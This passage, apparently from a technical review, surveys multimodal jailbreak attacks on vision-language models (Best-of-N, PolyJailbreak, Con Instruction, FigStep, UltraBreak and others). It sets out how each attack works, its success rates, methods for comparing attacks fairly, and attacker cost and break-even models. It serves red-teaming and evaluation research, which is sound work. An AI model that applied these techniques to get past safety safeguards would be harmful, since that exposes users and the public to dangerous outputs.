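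On MiniGPT-4, BAP had an average success rate of 68.2% over 13 categories, compared with 37.4% for the plain requests. On illegal activity, where the model usually refused, the rate rose from 2.1% to 59.0%. The first rewrite raised success the most, and the rate levelled off after about five rewrites. Two earlier attacks reached 44.0% and 47.8%, but the comparison favours BAP because it can use failed attempts to improve later ones.

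The same experiment gives some of the clearest evidence of why tailoring helps. Qi and colleagues' attack reached 44.0% with a separate adversarial image for each category of harm. When Ying and colleagues used the hate-speech image for every category, the average fell to 33.9%, below the rate for plain requests. In the same kind of test, the success rate of Liu and colleagues' topic pictures fell from 47.8% to about 32%. One model given the hate-speech image and a request for malware responded with hate speech. A badly matched picture can be less effective than no picture because it pulls the answer towards the wrong subject.

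PolyJailbreak uses only black-box access throughout the search. It first asks the target model about its safety rules and looks up public information about it. It then uses a library of strategies for disguising text, altering or generating images, and making a request more persuasive. For each request, one AI model writes the input, an image generator supplies the picture, and another model judges the target's answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses that judgment to choose the next combination of strategies. The search stops at the first success or after 15 steps.

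Wang and colleagues tested PolyJailbreak with 400 harmful instructions on eight models, and it averaged 83.3%. They also tested its text and images separately.

| Input | Average of eight models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 8.9% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Original request with optimized image | 21.1% | 25.0% | 0.5% |
| Optimized text only | 58.6% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
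| Optimized text and image | 83.3% | 97.3% | 34.5% |

The text contributes more on average, but the text and image together can succeed far more often than either alone. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither exceeded 26% alone, and together they reached 97%. Wang and colleagues argue that the text avoids triggering a refusal while the image provides a second way past the safeguards. But on LLaMA-3.2-Vision, adding the optimized image to the original request lowered success from 18% to 3%.

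PolyJailbreak succeeded against every model with at least 84 different combinations of strategies, and the 15 most common combinations accounted for only 31% to 59% of successes. This variety suggests that a small set of combinations would not be enough, but it doesn't prove it, because the search stops at the first combination that works and the common ones might also have worked on the remaining requests. Choosing strategies at random from the same library also worked well in the first five steps, though less well than the learned search, so a large part of PolyJailbreak's success comes from the library, which the attacker reuses.

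The paper says that PolyJailbreak outperformed existing methods on all eight models, but its results include two exceptions. FlipAttack, a text-only method that applies a simple transformation to the request, scored 90.5% on GPT-4.1 and 46.0% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. PolyJailbreak, which uses an elaborate search, scored 86.0% and 34.5% on the same models.

### Sampling variants until one succeeds

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) showed in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that an attacker needs neither strategy nor search. Best-of-N makes random changes to the request, sends the result to the model, has a judge check the answer, and repeats until an attempt succeeds or it has made $N$ attempts. Failed attempts don't influence later ones. For images, it draws the request as text with random fonts, sizes, colours and positions on a background of random coloured blocks. The attacker needs only ordinary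 access to the model.

The researchers tried up to 7,200 pictures for each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and checked apparent successes by hand. Best-of-N succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o, 33% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88% to Claude 3 Opus. Typed text worked better than pictures on every model they tested both ways. On GPT-4o, for example, text succeeded on 87% of requests with the same number of attempts.

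A success rate from Best-of-N means little without $N$. Suppose each attempt on request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p_i)^N$, so the expected success rate over $n$ requests is

$$\text{ASR}(N) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right].$$

The spread of the $p_i$ matters as much as their average. If half the requests succeed on 10% of attempts and the other half on 0.1%, the average is about 5%. With that average probability for every request, 100 attempts on each would jailbreak 99% of them. With the uneven split, 100 attempts jailbreak only 55%, and even 1,000 jailbreak only 82%. The easy requests succeed early, so most of the remaining attempts go to the hard ones.

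Hughes and colleagues found that their measurements closely followed a power law,

$$-\log \text{ASR}(N) = aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to each model. On this curve, success keeps rising towards 100% as $N$ grows, but each further gain takes many more attempts. Fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the image success rates at 7,200 with an average error of 6.3 percentage points. The predictions tended to be too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable.

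Later work disputes the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success does not follow a clean power law, and argues that a speed-up reported at very large $N$ could result from the limited size of the datasets. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports two groups of requests when it combines Best-of-N with other techniques. Some succeed on nearly every attempt, while a long tail rarely does. Its model of the data needed a separate group with a success probability of exactly zero, because so many requests never succeeded in 100 attempts.

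If some requests can never be broken, the success curve levels off below 100%. If they are only very hard to break, the curve keeps rising. A hundred failed attempts on a request can't show which is true, because even with a 1% chance of success per attempt, all 100 would fail 37% of the time. Hughes and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N might eventually break any request, but say this needs testing at much larger $N$.

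It is also debatable whether Best-of-N tailors its inputs to the request. Hughes and colleagues found no significant relationship between the random changes that worked and the content of the request. When they sent successful pictures again, the model complied only about 25% of the time. The random changes still matter, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet never complied when sent the same plain picture of a request 500 times. The attacker exploits both the variation in the pictures and the randomness of the model's answers.

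*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that, when Best-of-N altered the sound signal, some of the successful recordings were clean or only lightly modified versions of the request. An evaluator should therefore also send the unmodified request $N$ times, to avoid crediting the attack with answers that the model would have given anyway.

Attackers can easily combine Best-of-N with a universal trigger. Hughes and colleagues added a fixed opening text, optimized to work on many requests, to the words in each picture. The success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 32% to 70%, although they had to keep the size and position of the text constant to make the opening text fit. The attacker still samples separately for each request, but each sample is more likely to succeed.

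### Con Instruction and what "universal" leaves out

*Con Instruction* (Geng, Tran and colleagues, 2025) makes a new image or recording for every request, although its full title includes the phrase "Universal Jailbreaking". To make an image, the algorithm turns one instruction into word embeddings, then starts from random noise and adjusts it until the image's last few visual tokens lie close to those embeddings. Each instruction needs its own run, which takes about six to ten minutes.

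Here "universal" describes the method, which works on both vision and audio models. Geng and colleagues contrast it with attacks that use a single image for all instructions. They consider that a very hard task and attribute the lower scores of those attacks to its difficulty.

The next table sorts the attacks by the earlier test of what the attacker must repeat for each new request.

| Attack | What the attacker reuses | What changes with the request | Access |
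|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | Procedure and message | Words in the picture | Black-box |
| MM-SafetyBench | Procedure | Picture and question | Black-box |
| Visual cipher | Procedure and instructions | Symbol key and coded sentence | Black-box |
| BAP | Image | Text, after up to five rewrites | White-box for the image |
| PolyJailbreak | Strategy library | Text and image, after up to 15 steps | Black-box |
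| Best-of-N | Set of random changes | Up to 7,200 pictures | Black-box |
| Con Instruction | Procedure and optional message | Image or recording, after a search | Part of the model |

Labels in papers can also mislead in the other direction. Ying and colleagues call Qi and colleagues' attack "query-dependent", although it uses one image for each category of harm. By the same test, that image is universal within its category.

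Con Instruction needs less access than a white-box attack because it uses only the encoder, the layer that joins vision to language and the table of word embeddings, not the rest of the language model. It makes the image resemble the instruction, so it needs no target answer. Its success depends heavily on how resemblance is measured. On LLaVA-7B, using only the direction of the vectors or only the distance between them gave success rates below 3% on SafeBench, while using both gave 33.2%.

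The image can replace the typed request. On LLaVA-13B, with no accompanying text, Con Instruction succeeded on 74.2% of AdvBench requests, compared with 2.7% when the same requests were typed. As with FigStep, an attack counted as successful if any of five responses succeeded. On the smaller LLaVA-7B, the rate was 27.5%, largely because the model recognised the instruction in 42.7% of cases. Adding a fixed message that doesn't mention the request raised recognition to 80.6% and success to 72.0%.

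A long search for each image was modestly more successful than drawing the request as text. On SafeBench, Con Instruction with its best fixed message beat FigStep by 3 to 10 percentage points on all five vision models. A filter can read FigStep's text more easily, though, so an attacker facing a filter might still find the extra work worthwhile.

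## Comparing attack success on equal terms

Gong and colleagues reported an average success rate of 82.5% for FigStep on SafeBench, while Cui and colleagues reported 66.5%. The attack was the same, but the two tests used different models, selections of questions and judges, and Gong and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of five attempts worked. A universal trigger that scored 75% could therefore look better or worse than FigStep, depending on which figure it was compared with.

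An evaluator who wants to compare the designs, and not the test conditions, can follow six steps:

1. Choose harmful requests that played no part in making either trigger, and use them for both designs.
2. Allow both designs the same number of attempts per request.
3. Have the same judge mark every answer.
4. Measure how often the model complies with no attack at all.
5. Measure how often it complies with the attack's text but without its image.
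6. Put an interval around each success rate, and around the difference.

None of the published comparisons below follows all six, and the missing step often changes the conclusion.

### The same requests, and none from the search

The search fits a universal trigger to its training requests, so the trigger's score on them overstates how well it works on others. One image for LLaVA-7B, described earlier, scored 100% in training and 56% on held-out requests. A per-query attack searches on the test request by design, so its score isn't inflated in this way unless the attacker also used the test requests to tune the search method.

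Choosing the best of many triggers inflates scores in a similar way. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques for FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. They screened each combination on eight requests per domain (such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks), kept those that succeeded on at least four, and retested them on 24 new requests. If 1,000 combinations each had a true success rate of 25%, about 114 would pass the screen by luck, all with screening scores of 50% or more. Only about one of those 114 would reach 50% again in the retest.

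The requests also have to be clearly harmful. SafeBench has 50 questions on each of ten topics, including legal opinion, financial advice and health consultation. Cui and colleagues left out those three because models may differ on whether such questions are harmful, which could make success rates misleadingly high. They also removed the questions they had used to train UltraBreak. Together, these exclusions left 315 of the 500 questions.

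Disputable topics can raise the scores of two attacks and shrink the gap between them. Suppose one attack succeeds on 60% of the clearly harmful requests and another on 80%, and the model answers 95% of advice questions under either attack. If advice questions make up 30% of the test and clearly harmful requests the rest, the overall scores are 70.5% and 84.5%, and the gap falls from 20 points to 14.

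Timm and colleagues wrote 360 requests and tried to make half of them ask for information that would be harmful whatever reason the user gave for wanting it. Two experts rated each request in that half on whether someone could make it sound harmless without changing what it asked for. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives than about the other domains, because legitimate work uses some of the same materials and procedures.

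### The same number of attempts

A model can refuse a request once and answer it on the next try. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs*, sampled 40 answers to each of a set of inputs from MiniGPT-4. Some inputs never succeeded, some always did, and many fell in between. Xu and colleagues therefore give each input a jailbreak probability, which is the share of harmful answers in an endless series of samples:

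$$P = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(q, y_i),$$

where $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the model's answers to the same input and $J$ is the judge's verdict, as before. An estimate based on $n$ answers has a variance of $P(1-P)/n$, so small samples are noisy. For one input with a probability of about 50%, Xu and colleagues made ten estimates from five answers each, and these ranged from 0% to 80%. With 40 answers each, the estimates ranged from 37.5% to 60%.

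Averaging over hundreds of requests smooths out much of this noise, but it can't correct for a difference in the counting rule. If each answer has a 20% chance of being a jailbreak, the attack scores 20% when the evaluator counts one answer per request, and 67% when one jailbreak in five answers is enough. A universal trigger tested once and a per-query trigger tested five times could score 47 points apart even if they were equally effective.

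Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this mistake to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. A larger trial wouldn't help, because the two numbers measure different things. They also found that the average success rate can hide how much an attack gains from more attempts. On 100 harmful prompts, they changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. As the Best-of-N example showed, that spread affects how fast success rises with more attempts.

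Extra attempts also help the two designs differently. A universal attacker resends the same image, so a retry can succeed only because the model's answers vary randomly. A per-query attacker can also change the input and learn from each failure.

Changing the number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, reran 11 text attacks and counted every answer that each attack requested from the target model, including the failures. On Llama-3.1-8B, they compared Best-of-N with TAP, which uses a second language model to search for a wording that works. With a limit of five answers per request, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. With a limit of 100, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. *Fair ASR* recommends reporting the full curve of success rate against number of answers, so that readers can compare attacks at whatever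 limit a real service would impose.

### The same judge, checked on both designs

Cui and colleagues used a yes-or-no classifier from HarmBench. Under its rules, an attack fails if the answer is vague or very short, or if it discusses the harmful act without carrying out the request. An answer with a warning still counts as a success if it also does what the user asked. Under Niu and colleagues' looser rule, described earlier, an attack that produced direct harmful answers 6% of the time scored 33%.

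A yes-or-no verdict is still the same for a barely useful answer as for a detailed one. StrongREJECT, another automated judge, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it is. On AdvBench requests to Qwen2-VL-7B, the model used to make both triggers, the HarmBench classifier put UMK's success rate at 70.0% and UltraBreak's at 72.7%. Their average StrongREJECT scores were 0.36 and 0.45. The attacks overcame refusals about equally often, but the answers UltraBreak elicited seem to have been more useful to an attacker.

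Even an automated judge that applies several checks misclassifies some answers. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer passed three automated checks, which scored its compliance, its relevance and its inclusion of the harmful details that a full answer should contain. They compared the verdicts with human labels on 600 answers and found that the judge wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes.

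If $s$ is the true success rate, $f$ the share of failures that the judge passes and $m$ the share of successes that it misses, the measured rate is

$$(1-m)s + f(1-s).$$

With the error rates above, true success rates of 80% and 50% are measured as 62% and 39%. The gap shrinks, but the order holds because the judge has the same error rates for both attacks. Suppose instead that two attacks each have a true success rate of 60%, but the judge misses 10% of one attack's successes and 30% of the other's. With no false positives, the measured rates are 54% and 42%, a difference due entirely to the judge's errors.

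Timm and colleagues' judge missed 33% of the successes in biology and 11% in cybersecurity. An attack that makes the model answer in code, or as part of a puzzle, might also produce successes that are harder to recognise. Because the judge's error rate may differ between attack designs, the evaluator should label a sample of answers by hand for each design instead of relying on one overall error rate.

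### With no attack, and with the text alone

An attack's success rate means little unless we also know how often the model complies without the attack. In one of Cui and colleagues' tests, UltraBreak succeeded on 26% of requests to GPT-5, but the rate was already 24% with no attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack lowered the rate from 30% to 20%.

The baseline needs the same number of attempts as the attack. Timm and colleagues sent each plain request ten times and counted it as answered if any of the ten answers passed the judge, to imitate a user who keeps asking. For an image attack, it also helps to test an ordinary picture, as Qi and colleagues did, because any picture may change how a model responds.

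The text-only control matters because many image attacks, including UltraBreak, also change the text. If that text works just as well with no image, the attacker doesn't need the image, and a defence that cleans up images won't stop the attack. This control is easy to run for a universal trigger. For a per-query attack that moves the request into the picture, as FigStep does, the fair equivalent is a typed prompt with everything the picture contains. Gong and colleagues also ran that version, and the typed prompt succeeded far less often than the picture.

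### Intervals, and comparing request by request

An ASR measured on a sample of requests is an estimate of how the attack would do on all similar requests. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ requests, a common choice is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. At success rates near 70%, it extends about 5 points either way with 315 requests and about 14 with 40. If each design gets its own separate set of requests, an evaluator needs about 290 requests per design for an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 80% from one of 70%.

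When both attacks are tested on the same requests, an evaluator can compare them better by looking at the requests where only one succeeds. Suppose a per-query attack succeeds on 70 of 100 requests and a universal attack on 60. If the universal attack never succeeds where the per-query attack fails, the outcomes differ on ten requests, all favouring the per-query attack. Two equally good attacks would produce a split that lopsided about 0.2% of the time. If the outcomes instead differ on 50 requests and split 30 to 20 in favour of the per-query attack, equally good attacks would produce a gap at least that large about 20% of the time. The success rates are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart unless researchers publish the results for each request.

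### UltraBreak against FigStep

Cui and colleagues' SafeBench test does several of these things well. They made the UltraBreak image using Qwen2-VL-7B, then tested it and FigStep on five other models with the same 315 held-out requests and the same judge. Neither attack used the internal parameters of those five models. The table gives success rates in percent. The column for UltraBreak's text alone comes from a separate test that left out Kimi-VL.

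| Model | No attack | UltraBreak's text alone | UltraBreak | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.86 | 51.11 | 72.70 | 69.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.29 | 12.38 | 60.32 | 53.97 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.32 | 92.06 | 88.25 | 47.94 |
| Kimi-VL | 39.37 | – | 67.94 | 73.02 |
| GLM-4.1V | 46.03 | 7.62 | 66.03 | 88.25 |
| Average of all five | 40.57 | – | 71.05 | 66.54 |
| Average without LLaVA-1.6 | 30.64 | – | 66.75 | 71.19 |

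UltraBreak has a higher average success rate than FigStep, 71.05% against 66.54%, and Cui and colleagues conclude that it performs better overall while needing only one image. But its lead depends on LLaVA-1.6. Without that model, FigStep leads by 71.2% to 66.7%. LLaVA-1.6 complied with 80.32% of the requests without any attack. UltraBreak raised that rate by 8 points, while FigStep lowered it by 32, perhaps because the model had more trouble reading a request from a picture than answering it as text.

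Dropping a model after seeing the results is risky because the choice can change the comparison. Dropping GLM-4.1V instead of LLaVA-1.6, for example, would widen UltraBreak's lead to 11 points. LLaVA-1.6 is dropped because it rarely refused even without an attack, which anyone could check before testing either attack. A jailbreak is supposed to overcome refusals, so testing on this model mostly measures whether an attack disrupts answers it would have given anyway. Another solution is to keep every model but test each one only on the requests it refuses without an attack, as Gupta and colleagues did with audio.

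Neither average shows which design is stronger, because the results vary so much across the five models that each average mostly reflects which models the researchers included. The difference between the attacks ranges from 40 points in UltraBreak's favour on LLaVA-1.6 to 22 points in FigStep's favour on GLM-4.1V. An evaluator who has to protect GLM-4.1V should therefore worry more about FigStep, regardless of the average. On Qwen-VL-Chat, UltraBreak leads by 3 points, or ten requests, which is well within the margin of error.

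The text-only column shows why a control needs checking model by model. On the four models with a result, UltraBreak averaged 71.83% with its image and 40.79% without it. Compared with no attack, the text alone more than doubled success on Qwen-VL-Chat and cut it from 46% to under 8% on GLM-4.1V. These effects happened to cancel, so the text-only average was almost the same as the 40.88% average with no attack on the same four models. On LLaVA-1.6, the text worked slightly better without the image.

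LLaVA-1.6's results on AdvBench show even more clearly why a text-only control is needed. The model complied with 21.35% of the requests on their own, 91.15% with UltraBreak's text added, and 92.88% with both the text and the image. Without the text-only result, the full gain of about 72 points would appear to come from the universal image, which added less than two.

Cui and colleagues left FigStep out of their AdvBench and MM-SafetyBench comparisons because it needs a separate image for each request and so can't produce a universal trigger. That doesn't justify leaving it out of a comparison of success rates. A short script can make the image for a new request, and both Azulay and colleagues and the PolyJailbreak researchers ran FigStep on requests from outside SafeBench. On AdvBench, UltraBreak averaged 52.19% on the five models, compared with 5.96% for no attack. This shows that the universal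 attack works, but not whether an image made for each request would have worked better.

Attacks can also differ in the access they need. On MM-SafetyBench requests to MiniGPT-4, Xu and colleagues' universal image had a higher success rate than Liu and colleagues' topic pictures in all 13 categories, averaging 58% against 41%. However, the universal image came from a white-box search on MiniGPT-4 itself, whereas the topic pictures need no access to the model's internals. The owner of an open model can use this comparison to judge which attack is the greater threat, but it doesn't show that using one image for all requests is a better design than using a different image for each.

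### Jailbreak Connectivity, run both ways

The cleanest way to compare per-query and universal triggers is to run the same method separately for each request, then once for all requests. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports both versions of an attack on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B.

Most image attacks search for a single image that works. Zhang and colleagues argue that successful images belong to a connected region, so an attacker can move gradually from one to another through images that also work. To test this, they made two jailbreak images independently and tried 21 blends, evenly spaced along the straight line between them. Twelve still worked, and the failures were concentrated towards the middle.

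They then replaced the straight line with a curve:

$$\phi(u) = (1-u)^2 x_1 + 2u(1-u)\,x_c + u^2 x_2.$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two successful images, and $u$ runs from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. The third image, $x_c$, determines how the curve bends. The search adjusts $x_c$ to minimise the average loss along the curve. All 21 images sampled from the finished curve succeeded.

That is good evidence for a connecting path, but calling it a "region" claims more. The search bent the curve to avoid failures, and an image has so many pixels that there are many ways to route a curve around them. The path is useful to an attacker either way, because it supplies many different images for the same purpose, and blocking one doesn't block the rest.

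In the per-query version, the attacker builds a path for one request and its target answer. Its success rate averaged 84.01% over the 13 categories of MM-SafetyBench, compared with 5.86% for typed requests. In the universal version, the attacker searches without a request for an image that raises the probability of 100 harmful sentences, much as in Qi and colleagues' attack. The resulting image succeeded on an average of 34 of 40 unseen requests (85%) over five runs.

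The success rates of 84% and 85% don't show whether the attacker loses anything by using one image for everything, because the two versions faced different requests. Zhang and colleagues also ran Qi and colleagues' attack in both tests, and its results suggest that the 40 requests in the universal test were easier. It succeeded on 22.97% of requests in the per-query test, where it had training sentences chosen for each category, and on 17 of 40 (42.5%) in the universal test, where it had no obvious advantage. The success rate without an attack on the 40 requests would help to settle this, but the paper gives that rate only for the larger set.

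Forty requests is also a small sample. The Wilson interval around 34 out of 40 runs from about 71% to 93%, so the universal image could be anywhere from 13 points worse than the per-query figure to 9 points better, even if the requests were equally hard. The five runs don't narrow this range much, because they repeat the same 40 requests and so reduce only the noise from the model's random answers. For the same reason, the 1.61-point uncertainty that Zhang and colleagues report for the per-query average reflects variation between runs, not how the attack would do on a new set of requests.

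The per-query average includes the disputable advice topics. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the attack scored 100% on both financial advice and health consultation, and 82.55% on legal opinion. Removing those three categories lowers the average only from 84% to 81%, because the attack did well in almost every category. Zhang and colleagues' judge, GPT-6, also counted only 2% to 10% of the answers to typed advice questions as harmful. In Liu and colleagues' test, where an older model answered most typed advice questions, those topics raised the averages much more.

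### The same comparison in text

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, used the same search method to find both per-query and universal triggers for text-only models. Both versions used the same requests, 50 from each of four benchmarks. The per-query version produced a separate text suffix for each request, while the universal version produced one suffix for each set of 50.

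| Model | One suffix per request | One suffix per 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 20.5% | 12.5% |
| Vicuna | 31.5% | 37.5% |
| Falcon | 50.5% | 25.5% |
| Mistral | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| MPT | 45.5% | 30.0% |

The per-query suffixes did better than the universal ones on four of the five models, by 8 to 25 points, so Biswas and colleagues' description of the two versions as comparable favors the universal one. The universal suffixes also had an easier test, because the team scored them on the same 50 requests it had used to find them. The gap would probably be wider on held-out requests.

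Vicuna is the exception because of one universal suffix. On the JailbreakBench benchmark, that suffix succeeded on 30 of 50 requests, while the per-query suffixes succeeded on 15. On the other three benchmarks combined, the universal suffixes succeeded on 45 of 150 requests and the per-query suffixes on 48.

An interval based on the number of requests leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the search for a trigger. A universal score rests on a single search, so a lucky or unlucky result affects every request at once, whereas a per-query score averages over many separate searches and hardly changes with one lucky result. The evaluator should therefore make several universal triggers from different starting points and report how much their scores vary. An attacker can keep the best trigger, so the top score matters as well as the average, provided the evaluator chooses that trigger on one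 set of requests and measures it on another.

These results also conflict with earlier figures from Zou and colleagues, whose GCG search did better on Llama-2 with one suffix for all requests than with a separate suffix for each. Whether a universal or a per-query trigger is stronger in practice depends on the search method.

### How often a universal trigger has to work

A "universal" trigger is one that an attacker reuses, but the term doesn't indicate how often it works. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes universal jailbreaks as consistently getting past safeguards on a wide variety of harmful requests, but doesn't specify how consistently or how wide a variety. Papers on image attacks usually report an average ASR and set no minimum. UltraBreak's image counts as universal even though it succeeded on only 30% of AdvBench requests to GLM-4.1V.

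An average success rate can also hide where an attack fails. Zhang and colleagues' per-query attack averaged 85.77% on the open model InternVL3.5-8B but only 9.59% on requests for malware, where a simpler picture attack reached 42.33%. The average would mislead a defender who is mainly worried about malware.

Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, or cyber. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, they chose these domains because each tends to attract different attackers. People who build ransomware seldom build bombs, so a jailbreak that covers only one domain may be all an attacker needs.

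This rule can reverse a ranking based on averages. A jailbreak that succeeds on every request in two domains and none in the other three counts as universal despite averaging 40%, while one that succeeds on 70% of requests in every domain does not. Timm and colleagues' definition also includes reusable recipes, since some of their jailbreaks encode the request or turn it into a picture.

A fixed success threshold is reliable only if each jailbreak is tested on enough requests. Timm and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need 103 attempts to confirm that a jailbreak clears 75%. With that many attempts, there is a 5% risk of accepting a jailbreak whose true rate is exactly 75% and an 80% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 85%. Their final test used 72 requests per domain. A jailbreak that passes with exactly 54 successes has an interval of about 64% to 84%, so some jailbreaks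 near the threshold could land on the other side of it in a repeat test. The judge misses far more successes than it falsely reports, which tends to make measured success rates too low.

The strictest rule requires success on every item of a fixed list. It suits an attacker who needs all the steps of a long task, where one refusal can make the other answers useless. The result depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed per item. If the list has ten items and all attempts are independent, a trigger that works 90% of the time completes the list 35% of the time with one attempt per item. A trigger that works 50% of the time completes it about 0.1% of the time with one attempt per item, but 99% of the time with ten.

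## Counting the cost of each design

A universal trigger usually takes more work to make than any one per-query trigger, so it saves money only if the attacker uses it often enough. The number of uses needed depends on what each kind of work costs and how many attempts fail.

### What an attacker pays for

The table lists the main costs and where each one falls.

| Cost | Universal trigger | Per-query trigger |
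|---|---|---|
| Computing | One long search | A search for each request, or almost nothing if a script draws the picture |
| Calls to the target model | None during the search if the attacker uses a surrogate model, then at least one per request | From one per request to thousands |
| Labelled data | Training requests, usually with target answers, and held-out requests to check the result | A target answer for each request, if the search needs one |
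| Expert time | Designing and testing the trigger | Designing the method, and then any work on each request that isn't automated |
| Risk of being noticed | Rises with calls to the target | Rises with calls to the target, including failed attempts |

Computing can be cheap. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran text attacks on open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their gradient search took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor to cover 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. At an assumed rent of $1 an hour, that is at most five cents per request. They allowed only ten search steps, but even 250 would cost at most about $1.25 per request, far less than an hour of an expert's time.

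The risk of being noticed is harder to price. One way is to assume that each call to a commercial service has a small chance $d$ of getting the attacker's account banned, and that replacing the account costs $A$. Each call then adds $dA$ to the attacker's expected costs. If $d$ were 1%, an attacker would have an 82% chance of making 20 calls without a ban, but only an 8% chance of making 250.

### When a universal trigger pays for itself

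Suppose a universal trigger has a fixed cost $F$, a marginal cost $m$ for each request, and a success rate $p_u$. A per-query attack costs $c$ per request and has a success rate $p_q$. After $N$ requests, the universal attacker has spent $F + Nm$ and expects $Np_u$ successes. The two designs cost the same per success when

$$\frac{F + Nm}{N p_u} = \frac{c}{p_q}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $Np_u$ and solving for $N$ gives the break-even number of requests:

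$$N^* = \frac{F}{c\,p_u/p_q - m}.$$

A per-query attacker would spend $c\,p_u/p_q$ to match the successes that the universal trigger yields per request. Subtracting $m$ gives the universal attacker's saving per request, and dividing $F$ by that saving gives the number of requests needed to recover the fixed cost. If the saving is zero or negative, the universal attacker never recovers the fixed cost.

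In an invented example, a universal trigger costs 1,000 to make and 1 per use, and works 60% of the time. A per-query attack costs 50 per request and works 80% of the time. The universal trigger saves 50 × 0.6/0.8 − 1 = 36.5 per request, so $N^*$ is about 27.4 and it becomes cheaper from the 28th request. The last column of the table replaces the per-query search with a picture that costs 1.2 per request, as a rendered image might, and has the same 80% success rate.

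| Requests | Universal, cost per success | Per-query search | Cheap per-query picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 168.33 | 62.50 | 1.50 |
| 27 | 63.40 | 62.50 | 1.50 |
| 28 | 61.19 | 62.50 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 18.33 | 62.50 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.33 | 62.50 | 1.50 |

The universal trigger always has a higher cost per success than the cheap picture. Its cost per success falls as the attacker spreads the 1,000 over more requests, but never below $m/p_u$, which is 1.67.

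The success rate on held-out requests affects the break-even point as much as the costs do. If the universal trigger worked only 30% of the time, the attacker would need 57 requests instead of 28.

Someone who copies a published trigger doesn't incur $F$, so for that person the trigger has the lower total cost from the first request, provided the denominator is positive. A defender should therefore count all the requests anyone might send with the trigger, not just its creator's.

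Per-query methods can have a fixed cost too, since somebody has to write the script or build the library of strategies. If that cost is $G$, the numerator of the break-even fraction becomes $F - G\,p_u/p_q$. With $G$ = 400 in the first example, the break-even point falls from 27.4 requests to 19.2.

### Where the model is too simple

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that every request has the same chance of success. In practice, a universal trigger may work reliably on some requests and never on others. An attacker who can switch to a different request wastes only the failed attempt, but one who needs a particular answer may also have to run a per-query search.

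The formula also treats all successes as equally valuable. The universal trigger has a lower cost per success with 60 answers than the per-query search has with 80, but that doesn't help an attacker who needs one of the 20 additional answers.

A search for a universal trigger can also fail. If one search in four produced a usable trigger, the expected fixed cost in the example would be 4,000, and the universal trigger would have the lower total cost only from the 110th request. An attacker who has to remake the trigger after a model update incurs $F$ again.

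Attackers can also combine the two designs by sending the universal trigger first and running a per-query search only when it fails. In the example, this costs 1 + 0.4 × 50 = 21 per request instead of 50, so the savings make up for the upfront 1,000 after 35 requests. The combined success rate is at least 80%, because the per-query search runs on every request that the universal trigger misses. It would be higher if the universal trigger also worked on some requests where the search fails. The combination costs more per success than the universal trigger alone, but it suits an attacker who wants as many answers as possible.

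### Four measures of cost from 2026

Four papers from 2026 propose ways to include cost when measuring jailbreaks. All four test text attacks and count the effort spent on each request separately. None directly accounts for a fixed cost shared by many requests.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attack's effort in arithmetic operations. Passing $L$ tokens through a model with $P$ parameters takes about $2PL$ operations, and the backward pass that computes a gradient takes about twice as many. For each request, they add up the operations used by the target, the judge and any model that helps the attacker, stopping at the first success. They average these totals over the requests and report how much computation an attack needs to reach 50% success.

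On Qwen2.5-7B, fixed text templates reached a 50% success rate with 22.8 trillion operations per request. PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each refusal, needed 38.9 trillion, and GCG, the gradient search for a text suffix, needed 399.7 trillion. GCG also had the lowest success rate after ten steps, at 73%, compared with 94% for the templates and 97% for PAIR.

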